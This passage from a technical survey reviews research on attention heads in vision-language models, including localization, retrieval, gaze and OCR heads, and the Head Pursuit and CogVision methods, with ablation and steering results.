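| Criterion | Same heads for every image | Heads chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Spatial entropy only | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Both | 87.2 | 67.4 |

The heads that attend most to the image are therefore poor at locating objects, and so are the heads with the most compact attention, many of which may barely attend to the image. Choosing heads separately for each image lowers the score by about 20 points, because the most compact map for an image may come from a head that is focusing on something else. A head whose attention is compact across hundreds of images is a safer choice.

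### Locating an object without using the location

The three heads show where LLaVA-1.5 attends, but the model seems unable to give that location in text. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the coordinates, its accuracy on RefCOCOg was 2.92%, compared with 82.3% for the boxes from its heads. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 5.28% and 84.3%. Kang and colleagues suggest that localization heads may support text generation only indirectly.

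The figure of 2.92% probably understates what the model can do. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* also asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for box coordinates and found a 35% success rate, averaged over the usual threshold of 0.5 and two stricter ones. The task was easier in one respect, because each image contained only one object of the requested category. Even so, the 35% success rate shows that the model has some ability to report locations, and the RefCOCOg result may partly reflect the wording of the request or the expected format.

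In either case, the accuracy of the heads' boxes doesn't show that the model's answers depend on those heads. Kang and colleagues give one example of a possible connection, in which LLaVA-1.5-13B received a picture of bananas and the phrase "third from right". A localization head attended to both the third and the fourth banana, and the predicted location was wrong. But that location came from the attention maps, not from the model's written answer. Testing the connection would require checking whether the written answers go wrong on the same images, or changing the heads and seeing what happens to the answers.

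### Removing the heads

Kang and colleagues did not remove any localization heads. Later studies have removed heads from LVLMs but selected most of those heads in other ways.

#### One head at a time

Removing single heads reveals little. Members of the same group tested this in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, on a task where the model names the main object in a picture. They replaced what a head receives from the image with an average and measured the change in the model's score for the right word. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the score.

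They therefore removed many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here x is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is removed, and θ is the head's estimated contribution. For example, if removing a head tends to lower the score by 0.1, regardless of which other heads are removed, its θ is about 0.1. This simple model explained more than 77% of the variance in the score on average in all ten LVLMs tested.

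A small set of heads was enough to restore 80% of the original score. Lowering the score below 20% required removing many more heads, especially in larger models. This suggests that LVLMs have spare heads that can carry the same information, so a localization head could be useful without being necessary.

#### Heads that attend to the right box

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for heads that are necessary for grounding. They scored each head by how much it attends to the image tokens inside the true box while the model writes its answer, and called the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. They could set these heads to zero and measure the effect on the written boxes because newer LVLMs write coordinates accurately. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO.

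| Model | Unchanged | 20 random heads removed | Top 5 removed | Top 10 removed | Top 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 |

Accuracy in seven other LVLMs fell to between 5% and 21.4%. The models mostly still produced well-formed coordinates, but for the wrong place. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five heads lowered accuracy by seven points and removing ten lowered it by 76, which again fits the idea that a few heads can compensate for each other until too many are removed.

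Park and colleagues ran the same test on localization heads selected by Kang and colleagues' method. In all four models in the table, removing these heads lowered accuracy much less than removing visual retrieval heads did. The heads that are best for reading out an object's location therefore matter less than visual retrieval heads when the model writes that location.

One likely reason is that the two papers measure attention from different tokens. Kang and colleagues measure it from the end of the phrase, before the model has written anything, while Park and colleagues measure it from the tokens of the answer. When Park and colleagues scored heads from the tokens of the prompt instead, removing the top 20 lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only to 51.1%, compared with 20.4% for their usual method. But when they removed 50 heads, those chosen from the prompt did more damage than those chosen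 from the answer in two of the four models. Both methods seem to find many of the important heads, but scoring from the answer ranks them higher.

Which heads matter may also depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have different encoders but started from the same language model, and 18 of their top 20 visual retrieval heads have the same layer and head number. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which share an older language model, have 15 of their top 20 in common. Within a pair, removing from one model the heads found in the other did almost as much damage as removing its own.

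#### Heads that restore a missing object

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* ranks heads without using attention weights. It runs the model on a photograph and on a copy from which an editing model has removed the object. It then inserts one head's output from the original run into the run on the edited copy, and measures how much this helps the model predict the right coordinates:

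mediation fraction = (P_edited − P_patched) / (P_edited − P_original)

P is the perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. If P is 10 for the edited image, 2 for the original and 8 with one head's output inserted, the mediation fraction is (10 − 8)/(10 − 2), or 0.25.

Most heads had a value near zero. Those with high values were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA-1.5 models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5. Kang and colleagues' top two heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are in layer 14, within the LLaVA range, but they may not be the same heads, since each layer has 32 heads.

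Of the ten most important heads for locating an object, only two in LLaVA and one in InternVL were also among the ten most important for recognizing it. Yet removing the recognition heads also seriously impaired localization. The researchers conclude that the model first identifies the object and then finds its extent. If so, a large drop in grounding accuracy after removing a head doesn't prove that the head locates anything, because it may supply information that localization needs.

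#### Does the choice of token determine the result?

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared 12 ways of scoring heads by their attention to a target region, varying the question, the images, and the tokens from which they measured attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a median of only 49 of the top 100 heads stayed in the top 100 when the tokens changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 84 when photographs replaced comic strips.

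They then stopped each set of 100 heads from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about what a photograph showed. As a control, they subtracted the effect of doing the same with a photograph unrelated to the question. The table shows the drop in the probability of the right answer for heads selected on photographs.

| Request used to select the heads | Scored from the request's own tokens | Scored from the last prompt token |
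|---|---|---|
| "Find the truck" | 0.126 | −0.002 |
| "What is happening in the second panel?" | 0.036 | −0.002 |

The first set had a larger effect than any of 250 random sets from the same layers. The 100 heads with the most attention to the image had no effect either (−0.002). Attention sum alone was similarly a poor criterion in Kang and colleagues' test.

A second experiment comes closer to testing grounding. Kadir and Sonntag arranged four pictures in a grid and hid either the relevant picture or another one from the selected heads. Hiding the relevant picture had at most 1% of the largest possible effect when the heads were scored from the last token, and 25% to 53% when they were scored from the tokens of the request or the answer.

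This is a reason to doubt that localization heads are necessary, because Kang and colleagues also measure attention from the last text token. The evidence is indirect, because the 12 methods, unlike theirs, don't use spatial entropy and each selected 100 heads instead of three. There are also exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-9B, where heads scored from the last token had about as large an effect as the others.

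The results may also depend on the task. Kadir and Sonntag found that blocking the heads' attention only at the question and answer options had the full effect, while blocking it only at the last token had none. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* found almost the reverse in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The question's tokens received no significant image information, and the last few tokens before the answer were enough to preserve 98% of the score. The two studies used different models, but they also used different kinds of questions. A multiple-choice question names the possible answers, so the model can compare each with the image as it processes them, whereas an open question may give it little to look up until the end.

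#### Effects on other tasks

If visual retrieval heads find whatever the text refers to, removing them should impair other tasks besides writing bounding boxes. Park and colleagues confirmed this on seven sets of questions about images. In the four models in their table, removing 20 of these heads lowered accuracy by 18 to 26 points on questions about object attributes and by 13 to 22 points on counting. Removing random heads changed the results on the seven sets by less than five points.

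This supports a general role in looking things up, but it makes the heads harder to distinguish from heads that carry image information of any kind. Kadir and Sonntag raise this objection and also criticize comparing against a single random set of heads. Removing 20 random heads from LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, one of the models Park and colleagues tested, lowered RefCOCO accuracy by eight points, so the choice of random heads can matter.

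*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. The heads important for localization only partly overlapped with those important for relations, but removing the localization heads also strongly reduced accuracy on relations.

Removing heads that contribute vision information doesn't always make a model less accurate. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing the top 20 such heads lowered the share of accurate image captions from 83% to 66%. On questions about images, accuracy rose from 68% to 72% with five or ten heads removed and returned to 68% with 20. The paper concludes that removing the heads degrades the model's output, but its results support this only for captions. The model may have been able to answer many of the questions using a few remaining heads, or without detailed information from the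 image.

### Redirecting the heads

Instead of removing a head, researchers can force it to attend to a different place. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with comic strips of six panels. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn and scored every head by its attention to the panel in question:

gaze score = (a₁₁ + a₂₂ + … + a₆₆) / 6

where a₂₂, for example, is the head's attention to panel 2 when the question is about panel 2. A head that divides all of its attention equally among the panels scores 1/6, while one that always puts all of it on the right panel scores 1.

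Blocking attention to all but one panel in the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, made the model describe the remaining panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting random heads failed, and redirecting all heads produced nonsense. The method also worked on ordinary photographs, where the model named the object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when other heads were redirected.

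Gandikota and Bau tried the same intervention on localization heads. The ten best localization heads were almost entirely different from the ten best gaze heads. The intervention redirected answers at a rate well above chance, but less reliably than with gaze heads. Forcing localization heads to attend to one region can therefore influence an answer, but this doesn't show that these heads normally determine it, because the intervention puts far more attention on one region than the model would by itself.

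Kadir and Sonntag cast doubt on what such experiments show about particular heads. They directed heads to either the right picture or a wrong one in grids of four photographs, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. None of the 12 sets of heads they selected clearly beat random heads from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so almost any set could look good or bad if it is compared with only one random set, which is how Gandikota and Bau tested gaze heads. In a preliminary test with a weaker intervention, several of the selected sets differed from random ones, which suggests that the usual strength hides real differences.

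#### Where redirection fails

Redirecting gaze heads worked poorly in the LLaVA models. The best results were 39.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, compared with 60% to 83% for the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models. Kang and colleagues' method works very well on LLaVA-1.5-13B, so a model can have heads that locate objects accurately without having heads that are easy to steer.

Gandikota and Bau suggest that steering depends on whether the image encoder was trained together with the language model, as it was in the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models but not in LLaVA. Image size is another possible explanation. LLaVA-1.5 normally pads an image to a square and shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels. If the image had six panels side by side, each would then be at most 56 pixels (four patches) wide, which leaves little detail to describe.

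#### One step of several

Even a head that does influence the answer may perform only one step. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) divides the process of describing a series of items into steps, such as choosing the next item, reading it from the image, and putting it into words. Of the 32 heads it assigns to the reading step, 23 are among the 100 published gaze heads. Only three of the 18 heads for choosing the item are on that list, and none of the 16 heads for language are. A score based on attention to the described region would miss heads that select which region to describe.

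### Visual heads and heads that read text

Other searches use similar measurements to find broader or narrower kinds of head. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) searched nine LVLMs for "visual heads", which focus on image tokens in general. The heads' positions and behavior varied with the model and its training. According to Kadir and Sonntag, the evidence for these heads is their attention patterns. The poor results for heads selected by attention sum alone are a reason not to assume that the models use the visual heads.

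*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) also requires concentrated attention, measured as low entropy, along with a high share of attention on the image. It selects heads in five models using 1,500 questions about text in photographs. Unlike Kang and colleagues' spatial entropy, its entropy does not depend on how the patches are arranged. If a head splits its image attention equally between two patches, this entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, wherever they are. Spatial entropy is also 0.69 if the patches are in opposite corners, but 0 if they are next to each other. Spatial entropy is therefore better suited to objects, which usually occupy neighboring patches.

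The term "visual heads" doesn't always mean the same thing. *SparseMM* (2025) compares removing its visual heads with removing random ones on OCRBench and TextVQA, which both require reading text in images, so the results can't show whether the heads matter for images without text. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) tests heads for eight functions, including low-level and high-level visual perception.

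#### OCR heads

*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) looks for heads that read text in images, which it calls optical character recognition (OCR) heads. They are the LVLM counterpart of CLIP's text heads, but an LVLM can also write down what it reads. Park and colleagues give a head a point when the token it attends to most, as the model writes its answer, lies in the region that contains the answer, and they average these points over many examples to get the head's score.

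The main detectors compare as follows:

| Heads | Attention measured from | What gives a high rank | Needs marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization heads | Last text token | Compact attention in many images | No |
| Gaze heads | Last prompt token | Attention to the panel in question | Yes |
| Visual retrieval heads | Tokens of the answer | Attention inside the true box | Yes |
| OCR heads | Tokens of the answer | Strongest attention on the right text | Yes |

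The OCR score counts only the token with the most attention. Suppose a head puts 30% of its attention on one background token and 70% on 20 tokens inside the right region, 3.5% each. It scores zero by the OCR method but 0.7 by Park and colleagues' method. Counting only the strongest token makes sense for a word that covers one or two tokens, but less so for a large object.

*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* tested the OCR heads by removing them and by shifting attention away from sink tokens, and concluded that the heads are vital for reading. Park and colleagues found that removing OCR heads damaged grounding on RefCOCO less than removing visual retrieval heads did, so reading and grounding rely at least partly on different heads.

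Researchers disagree about how distinct OCR heads are from retrieval heads, which copy relevant words from a long text. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* describes OCR heads as a separate group that is larger and more consistently active across inputs. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds that the two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, and argues that reading an image uses the same general mechanism as copying text. It also finds that after models are trained further on reading documents, most of the same heads remain important, but their relative strength changes.

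Both findings could be right, because two groups can overlap and still differ in size and in how often they are active. Removing the heads that belong to only one group would help to show whether the groups have different roles. If removing the OCR heads that are not retrieval heads impairs reading text in images but not copying text, those heads have a separate role.

#### Using the heads in training

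*Look at Where You Think* (2026) finds localization heads in newer LVLMs that reason at length before answering, then trains the models so that these heads attend to the regions relevant to the question. The training requires images with these regions marked, and the heads have to be found again for each new model. Even if the training helps, that wouldn't prove that the original model relied on these heads, since the training could have created the dependence.

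## Surveying heads for many roles in vision-language models

The searches for localization heads and OCR heads each cover one role. Two methods from 2025 instead score every head in an LVLM's language model for any role a researcher can define. Head Pursuit defines a role by a list of words, such as the names of colors, and measures how much of a head's output those words account for. CogVision defines a role by a set of questions, such as those that require arithmetic, and tests whether a classifier can recognize these questions from the head's output.

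### Describing a head with output words

A language model has an unembedding matrix, which contains one direction for each token the model can output. The model takes the dot product of its final vector with every direction, and tokens with higher values are more likely to be chosen next. A head that writes along the direction for "red" therefore makes "red" more likely. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses these directions as the pool of candidate descriptions, since a language model has no separate text encoder to compare its heads with. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied the principal components of CLIP's heads.

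Their algorithm is simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), a standard method for rebuilding many vectors from a few shared directions. For one head, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a dataset and record the vector that the head writes for each example, averaged over the tokens of the prompt or, in an LVLM, over the image tokens.
2. Take the dot product of each candidate direction with every recorded vector, and add up the absolute values.
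3. Add the token with the highest sum to the list.
4. Calculate the weights of all the chosen tokens that best reconstruct each vector, and subtract the reconstruction.
5. Go back to step 2 with what remains, and stop when the list is long enough.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on this work, relates SOMP to TextSpan, the method for describing CLIP's heads. One difference is that TextSpan uses only the variation between images, whereas the published version of SOMP starts from the head's full output. Suppose a head writes (5, 1) for one example and (5, −1) for another. SOMP would first choose a token along the first axis, where the absolute values add up to 10, compared with 2 along the second. TextSpan would choose a text along the second axis, because the outputs don't vary along the first.

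#### From a word list to a ranking

To score heads for a concept such as color, Basile and colleagues run SOMP, usually for 50 rounds, using only the directions for a list of related words. A head's score is the share of its variance that the selected directions explain. They rank all the heads by this score.

The score measures the share of a head's output that relates to the concept, not the size of that contribution. Suppose the color words cover only the first of two axes. Head A writes (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images, so the color axis accounts for 18 of the total squared length of 20, and the head scores 90%. Head B writes (6, 0), (−6, 0), (0, 6) and (0, −6) and scores 50%. Head A ranks higher, although head B's output ranges twice as far along the color axis.

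The ranking also depends on which words are on the list and how the model splits them into tokens. In Gemma3-12B, a list of sentiment words led SOMP to select heads that write individual letters, because the model splits some of those words into several tokens. The researchers had to restrict the list to single-token words. They acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy list can point to the wrong heads.

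Like TextSpan, Head Pursuit describes only direct contributions. If a head writes a signal that doesn't resemble any color word but that later layers turn into color words, the head will get a low score for color.

### Head Pursuit in a text-only model

Basile and colleagues first applied the method to Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads, using trivia questions. The table shows the first five tokens from SOMP alongside those from the logit lens, an older technique that compares one vector at a time with the token directions. They got a single list from the logit lens by counting which tokens appeared most often among the top five for each question.

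| Head | Their label | SOMP | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18H27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| L24H20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American (twice), Americans, California, America |
| L25H14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| L30H28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u (twice), n, 9 |

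The SOMP lists are less repetitive for the same reason that TextSpan's are. But the logit lens results can still suggest a different label. "Sunday" and "breakfast" fit "times" better than "months", and L18H27 may have as much to do with recent news as with politics.

To test whether the ranking predicts behavior, the researchers selected heads for country names and reversed the sign of those heads' outputs. About 6% of the trivia questions in the test set have country names as answers. Inverting eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on these questions, while performance on the others fell more slowly. Inverting random heads from the same layers had little effect. Inverting heads selected with the logit lens hurt performance on both kinds of question equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but were not specific to countries.

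A second test concerned offensive language. A separate language model extracted toxic words from Mistral's responses to two sets of provocative prompts, and the researchers inverted the heads that ranked highest for those words. With 32 heads inverted, the number of toxic responses fell to 66% of the original on one set and 49% on the other. The figures were 71% and 68% for heads chosen with the logit lens, and 113% and 95% for random heads. Toxic words outside the selection list also became less frequent, so the heads seem to cover more than the exact words used to find them. These measures don't show whether the responses stayed fluent and relevant.

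### Inverting heads in LLaVA

The main LVLM in the study is LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose language model started from Mistral-7B. Basile and colleagues asked it to classify images from six datasets. For each dataset, they used the category names as the word list and inverted the highest-ranked heads. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unmodified model's accuracy. The figures for random heads are medians over ten random sets, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set.

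| Dataset | 16 selected heads | 32 selected heads | 32 logit lens heads | 32 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28 | 12 | 14 | 99 |
| House numbers | 25 | 17 | 24 | 102 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 64 | 42 | 66 | 74 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 82 | 46 | 48 | 93 |
| Textures | 94 | 58 | 102 | 96 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 3 | 7 | 88 |

Inverting 32 selected heads, about 3% of the total, reduced performance far more than inverting random ones on every dataset. The gap was smallest on EuroSAT, where inverting random heads also lowered accuracy by a quarter. On four of the six datasets, the logit lens was almost as good as SOMP at finding heads whose inversion hurts performance. SOMP's advantage is clearest on EuroSAT and textures, or when only a few heads are inverted.

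Datasets with related content tended to share heads. The top 16 heads for handwritten digits overlapped substantially with those for house numbers, and the top heads for the two datasets of overhead images overlapped substantially with each other. Intervening on heads selected on one dataset also reduced accuracy more on related datasets. For example, intervening on the heads for handwritten digits or house numbers lowered accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show speed limits.

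This supports the idea that some heads handle numbers wherever they appear, but part of the overlap comes from the method. Both digit datasets have the same ten categories, so they give SOMP the same word list, and only the images differ. EuroSAT and RESISC45 also share some category names, such as "forest" and "river". A better test would use different word lists for the two digit datasets, such as numerals for one and spelled-out numbers for the other.

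#### Seeing a digit or naming it

The classification results don't show whether the model stopped recognizing the images or stopped naming them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the category name exactly, and the researchers had selected heads that write along the directions of those names. Inverting these heads therefore pushes the model away from the words it needs to answer.

The results for handwritten digits suggest that this happened. Inverting 32 selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered accuracy on this task to zero. A model that couldn't see the digits and guessed one at random would be right about 10% of the time, so these models must have either stopped answering with digits or systematically avoided the right one. Asking them whether two digits are the same, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers, would help separate recognizing digits from naming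 them.

#### Adding and removing words in captions

In a gentler test, the researchers made word lists for color, sentiment and quantity, then had LLaVA-NeXT-7B write one-sentence captions for photographs. They either inverted the selected heads or multiplied their output by 5. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions people wrote for the same picture. All figures are percentages of the unmodified model's.

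| Words | Words left, 16 heads inverted | CIDEr | Words left, 16 random heads inverted | Words, 32 heads amplified | CIDEr | Words, 32 random heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 18 | 91 | 115 | 244 | 89 | 96 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 98 | 132 | 457 | 88 | 102 |
| Quantity | 10 | 83 | 103 | 161 | 90 | 93 |

Inverting 16 heads removed most of the target words while CIDEr stayed above 80% of its original value, and amplifying 32 heads increased the target words by more than 60%. Random heads had no comparable effect, and the captions remained readable, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. This is the study's best evidence that the selected heads have the roles their word lists suggest.

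The sentiment percentages are probably based on very few words. The published ratios are consistent with a baseline of only 30 sentiment words across all the captions. If so, inverting 16 heads reduced the count to three, and amplifying 32 heads raised it to 137. The effect is still much larger than the variation between random sets, but the 457% figure is less precise than it looks.

A high CIDEr score also doesn't mean that the new caption is true. Inverting the quantity heads changed a caption about two men holding a large check to one about a man holding a check, which removed the number by changing the claim. Amplifying the same heads changed a caption about two women walking dogs to one about three people walking two dogs. By contrast, removing "pink" from a description of a dachshund's sweater made the caption less detailed but left it correct.

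Control was weaker in some other models. In Gemma3-12B, inverting eight color heads cut color words to 33%, but inverting 32 left them at 106%. Inverting 32 random heads cut color words to 27%, but only because the captions degraded badly, with CIDEr dropping to 25%. Judged by color words alone, the random heads would have seemed to control color better than the selected ones. Basile and colleagues suggest that smaller sets work better in Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL because these models have fewer heads.

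#### What changing the sign adds

Inverting a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head normally writes the vector h to the residual stream, removing it changes the stream by −h, while inverting it makes the head write −h instead, which changes the stream by −2h.

For example, suppose the other components give "red" a value of 3 and "blue" a value of 2, and one head adds 2 to "red". The model answers "red", which wins by 5 to 2. If we remove the head, "red" still wins by 3 to 2, so the model didn't need the head. If we invert the head so that it subtracts 2, "red" falls to 1 and the model answers "blue", so a test based on inversion would make the head look necessary.

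The random heads received the same treatment, so comparing them with the selected heads is fair. The comparison shows that the selected heads have more influence over certain words, but not that the model depends on those heads. Zero-ablating or mean-ablating them would test that.

The method also changes heads at more positions than it measures. In LLaVA, it scores a head by its output at the image tokens but intervenes at every position, including the text tokens from which the model produces its answer. A color head might affect the answer mainly through its output at those text tokens. Basile and colleagues propose inverting heads only at the image tokens in future work, which would show how much of the effect comes from processing the image.

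### Scoring heads with questions

Many roles have no obvious word list. A head that helps with arithmetic or drawing a conclusion could affect almost any word. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* therefore defines roles by the kind of question a model is answering.

Its dataset, CogVision, started with 2,000 questions about images from nine existing collections. GPT-4.1 broke each question into simpler subquestions and assigned each of them to one of eight functions. Annotators then discarded badly constructed examples and corrected the function labels, which left 1,409 questions with 5,744 subquestions. The functions are:

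| Function | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Low-level visual reception | Color, shape, size, position |
| High-level visual reception | Objects, patterns, whole scenes |
| Visual knowledge recall | What things usually look like |
| Language information extraction and understanding | Finding and understanding relevant text |
| Language knowledge recall | Facts and formulas |
| Math reasoning | Counting, comparison, arithmetic |
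| Inference | Conclusions not stated directly |
| Decision-making | Choosing among the options |

In one example, the image is a table of patients from a medical study, and the question asks for the odds ratio. The subquestions require reading the four numbers in the table (high-level visual reception), recalling the formula (language knowledge recall), calculating the result (math reasoning), and picking the matching option (decision-making).

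Some questions fit more than one category. CogVision's longer definitions list "number" among the low-level visual features, but counting belongs to math reasoning, so a subquestion about how many objects are visible could reasonably go in either group.

#### One probe for each head and function

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. CogVision uses one for every combination of a head and a function, as follows:

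1. The LVLM answers a subquestion. Its prompt includes the main question and the earlier subquestions with their answers.
2. Another language model picks the most informative tokens in the answer, such as "fire" and "hydrant".
3. The researchers average the head's output over these tokens. They attach a second vector, the average output of all the heads in the same layer.
4. A probe learns to tell correct answers for the target function from an equal number of correct answers for other functions.
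5. The probe's accuracy is the head's score for that function.

The probe calculates

p = sigmoid(θ·x)

where x is the combined vector and θ contains the learned weights. The sigmoid function turns the dot product into a probability between 0 and 1. The training examples are balanced, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads reached an accuracy above 0.9 across the eight functions. About 2% did so for high-level visual reception, about 2% for math reasoning, and less than 1% for each of the others. The researchers conclude that these functions depend on a small number of specialized heads. But this count depends on the cutoff, which excludes a head with an accuracy of 0.85 even though it contains a lot of information about the function.

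Specialization is also incomplete. In the same model, 18% of the selected heads ranked highly for more than one function.

### What the probes can detect

#### Information from the rest of the layer

Because of the average in step 3, a probe's accuracy doesn't depend only on its own head. Suppose a layer has 28 heads. One writes 28 when the question involves math and 0 otherwise, while the other 27 always write 0. The layer's average is then 1 for math questions and 0 for all others. Every probe in the layer receives this average, so the probes for all 28 heads can reach 100% accuracy.

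The researchers added the average because earlier work suggested that functions vary with depth. Their own comparison shows how much it matters. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they selected math heads with and without the average, then masked them and counted how many answers stayed essentially the same:

| Probe's input | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output only | 92.7% | 85.4% |
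| Head's output and layer average | 87.8% | 2.4% |

The paper treats the layer average as an improvement because masking the resulting heads does more damage. The damage might also be greater because the average raises the scores of all the heads in an informative layer, so that the selected heads come from just a few layers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has 36 layers of 16 heads, so a tenth of its heads would fill more than three layers. Disabling most of a layer might break the model regardless of what its heads do. Testing this would require masking random heads from the same layers rather than from across the network.

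#### Clues in the answers

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies a function. Answers to decision-making subquestions often begin with an option letter, and answers to math subquestions usually contain numbers. Because the probes use the head's output at the answer tokens, a head that responds to numerals could appear to be a math head.

A probe might also use a subquestion's position as a clue. Decisions usually come last, after many earlier answers, so the probe might recognize them from the length of the prompt. The researchers found that wording and length overlapped broadly among the eight functions, but they made this comparison on the subquestions, not on the answers or whole prompts. The test would be stricter if it included answers that contain numbers but require no calculation, such as reading a date.

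#### Present but unused

Even a clean probe shows only that a head's output contains certain information. The rest of the model may ignore it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, tested this for a different role, finding the relevant one of several images. (They are not the group that studied visual retrieval heads.)

One study ranked the heads of four large vision-language models in two ways. "Pointer heads" attend most to the right image. "Writer heads" are those whose output lets a small trained classifier pick the right image from 1,200 candidates. The classifier was correct in 47% to 60% of cases with the best writer heads, compared with 8% to 10% with the median head. The top 100 heads in the two rankings had only 35 to 47 heads in common.

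The researchers then removed heads while the models answered yes-or-no questions about one image among several. Removing heads that ranked highly in both ways lowered accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only writers had about the same effect as removing random heads, even though a classifier could predict the right answer from their output.

Heads in both top 100s may rank higher within each list, so the larger effect could partly come from choosing stronger heads. That possibility doesn't affect the result for the heads that were only writers. Their scores show why a successful probe can't establish that the model uses a head.

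CogVision's researchers don't rely on accuracy alone. They also disabled the selected heads to see what the models could no longer do.

### Masking a tenth of the heads

For each function, they multiplied the output of the top 10% of heads by a very small number, such as 0.001, which is almost the same as zero-ablation. They compared this with masking the same number of random heads. The table shows results for the two Qwen models, averaged over five runs. A language model judged the answers, except for results marked with an asterisk, which measure text similarity.

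| Function | 3B: random heads | 3B: selected heads | 7B: random heads | 7B: selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level visual reception | 71.0 | 12.9 | 83.2 | 30.0 |
| High-level visual reception | 86.1* | 16.7* | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| Math reasoning | 89.8* | 0.0* | 72.9* | 72.6* |
| Decision-making | 71.9* | 4.7* | 79.2* | 27.0* |

Most of the drops are large, but they aren't consistent. Masking the math heads of the smaller model left no acceptable answers, while masking those of the larger model did no more harm than masking random heads. The paper describes the difference between selected and random heads as significant in nearly all cases, but in its tests of six models and eight functions, 11 of the 48 comparisons had a p-value above 0.05.

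Masking a tenth of the heads also disables many at once. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that is 78 of 784 heads, whereas Head Pursuit inverts 8 to 32. Only a few heads in a set that large might matter for the function.

Some of the lost answers look like general failure. In one example from the paper, the model was asked what a road sign instructs drivers to do. After masking, it wrote "Your answer here", apparently copying a placeholder from its instructions. This counts as a language-understanding error, but the model may only have lost the ability to follow the required format.

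Unusual activations probably aren't the main reason masking hurts performance. The researchers also replaced the selected heads' outputs with outputs recorded on questions about a different function, which gave later layers more realistic values. Performance in the 3B model still fell sharply, and on language knowledge recall it fell to between 10% and 13%, compared with 57% under masking. The researchers give no matching figures for random heads, so this doesn't show how much of the damage was specific to the selected ones.

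#### Testing one function's heads on another

The researchers masked the heads for one function and tested another to check whether the heads had a specific role or were just important in general. They report that masking a function's own heads usually damaged it clearly more than masking the heads for an unrelated function.

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a related, more detailed study of text-only models. It used a similar dataset and compared two functions, retrieval (finding information in the prompt) and knowledge recall. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed essentially the same after masking.

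| Model | Masked heads | Retrieval questions | Recall questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each group of heads mattered mainly for its own function. But in Llama3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads hurt knowledge recall even more than masking the recall heads did. On another measure, which scores text quality, the recall heads mattered more for recall. The retrieval heads in this model seem to do something that both retrieval and recall questions need.

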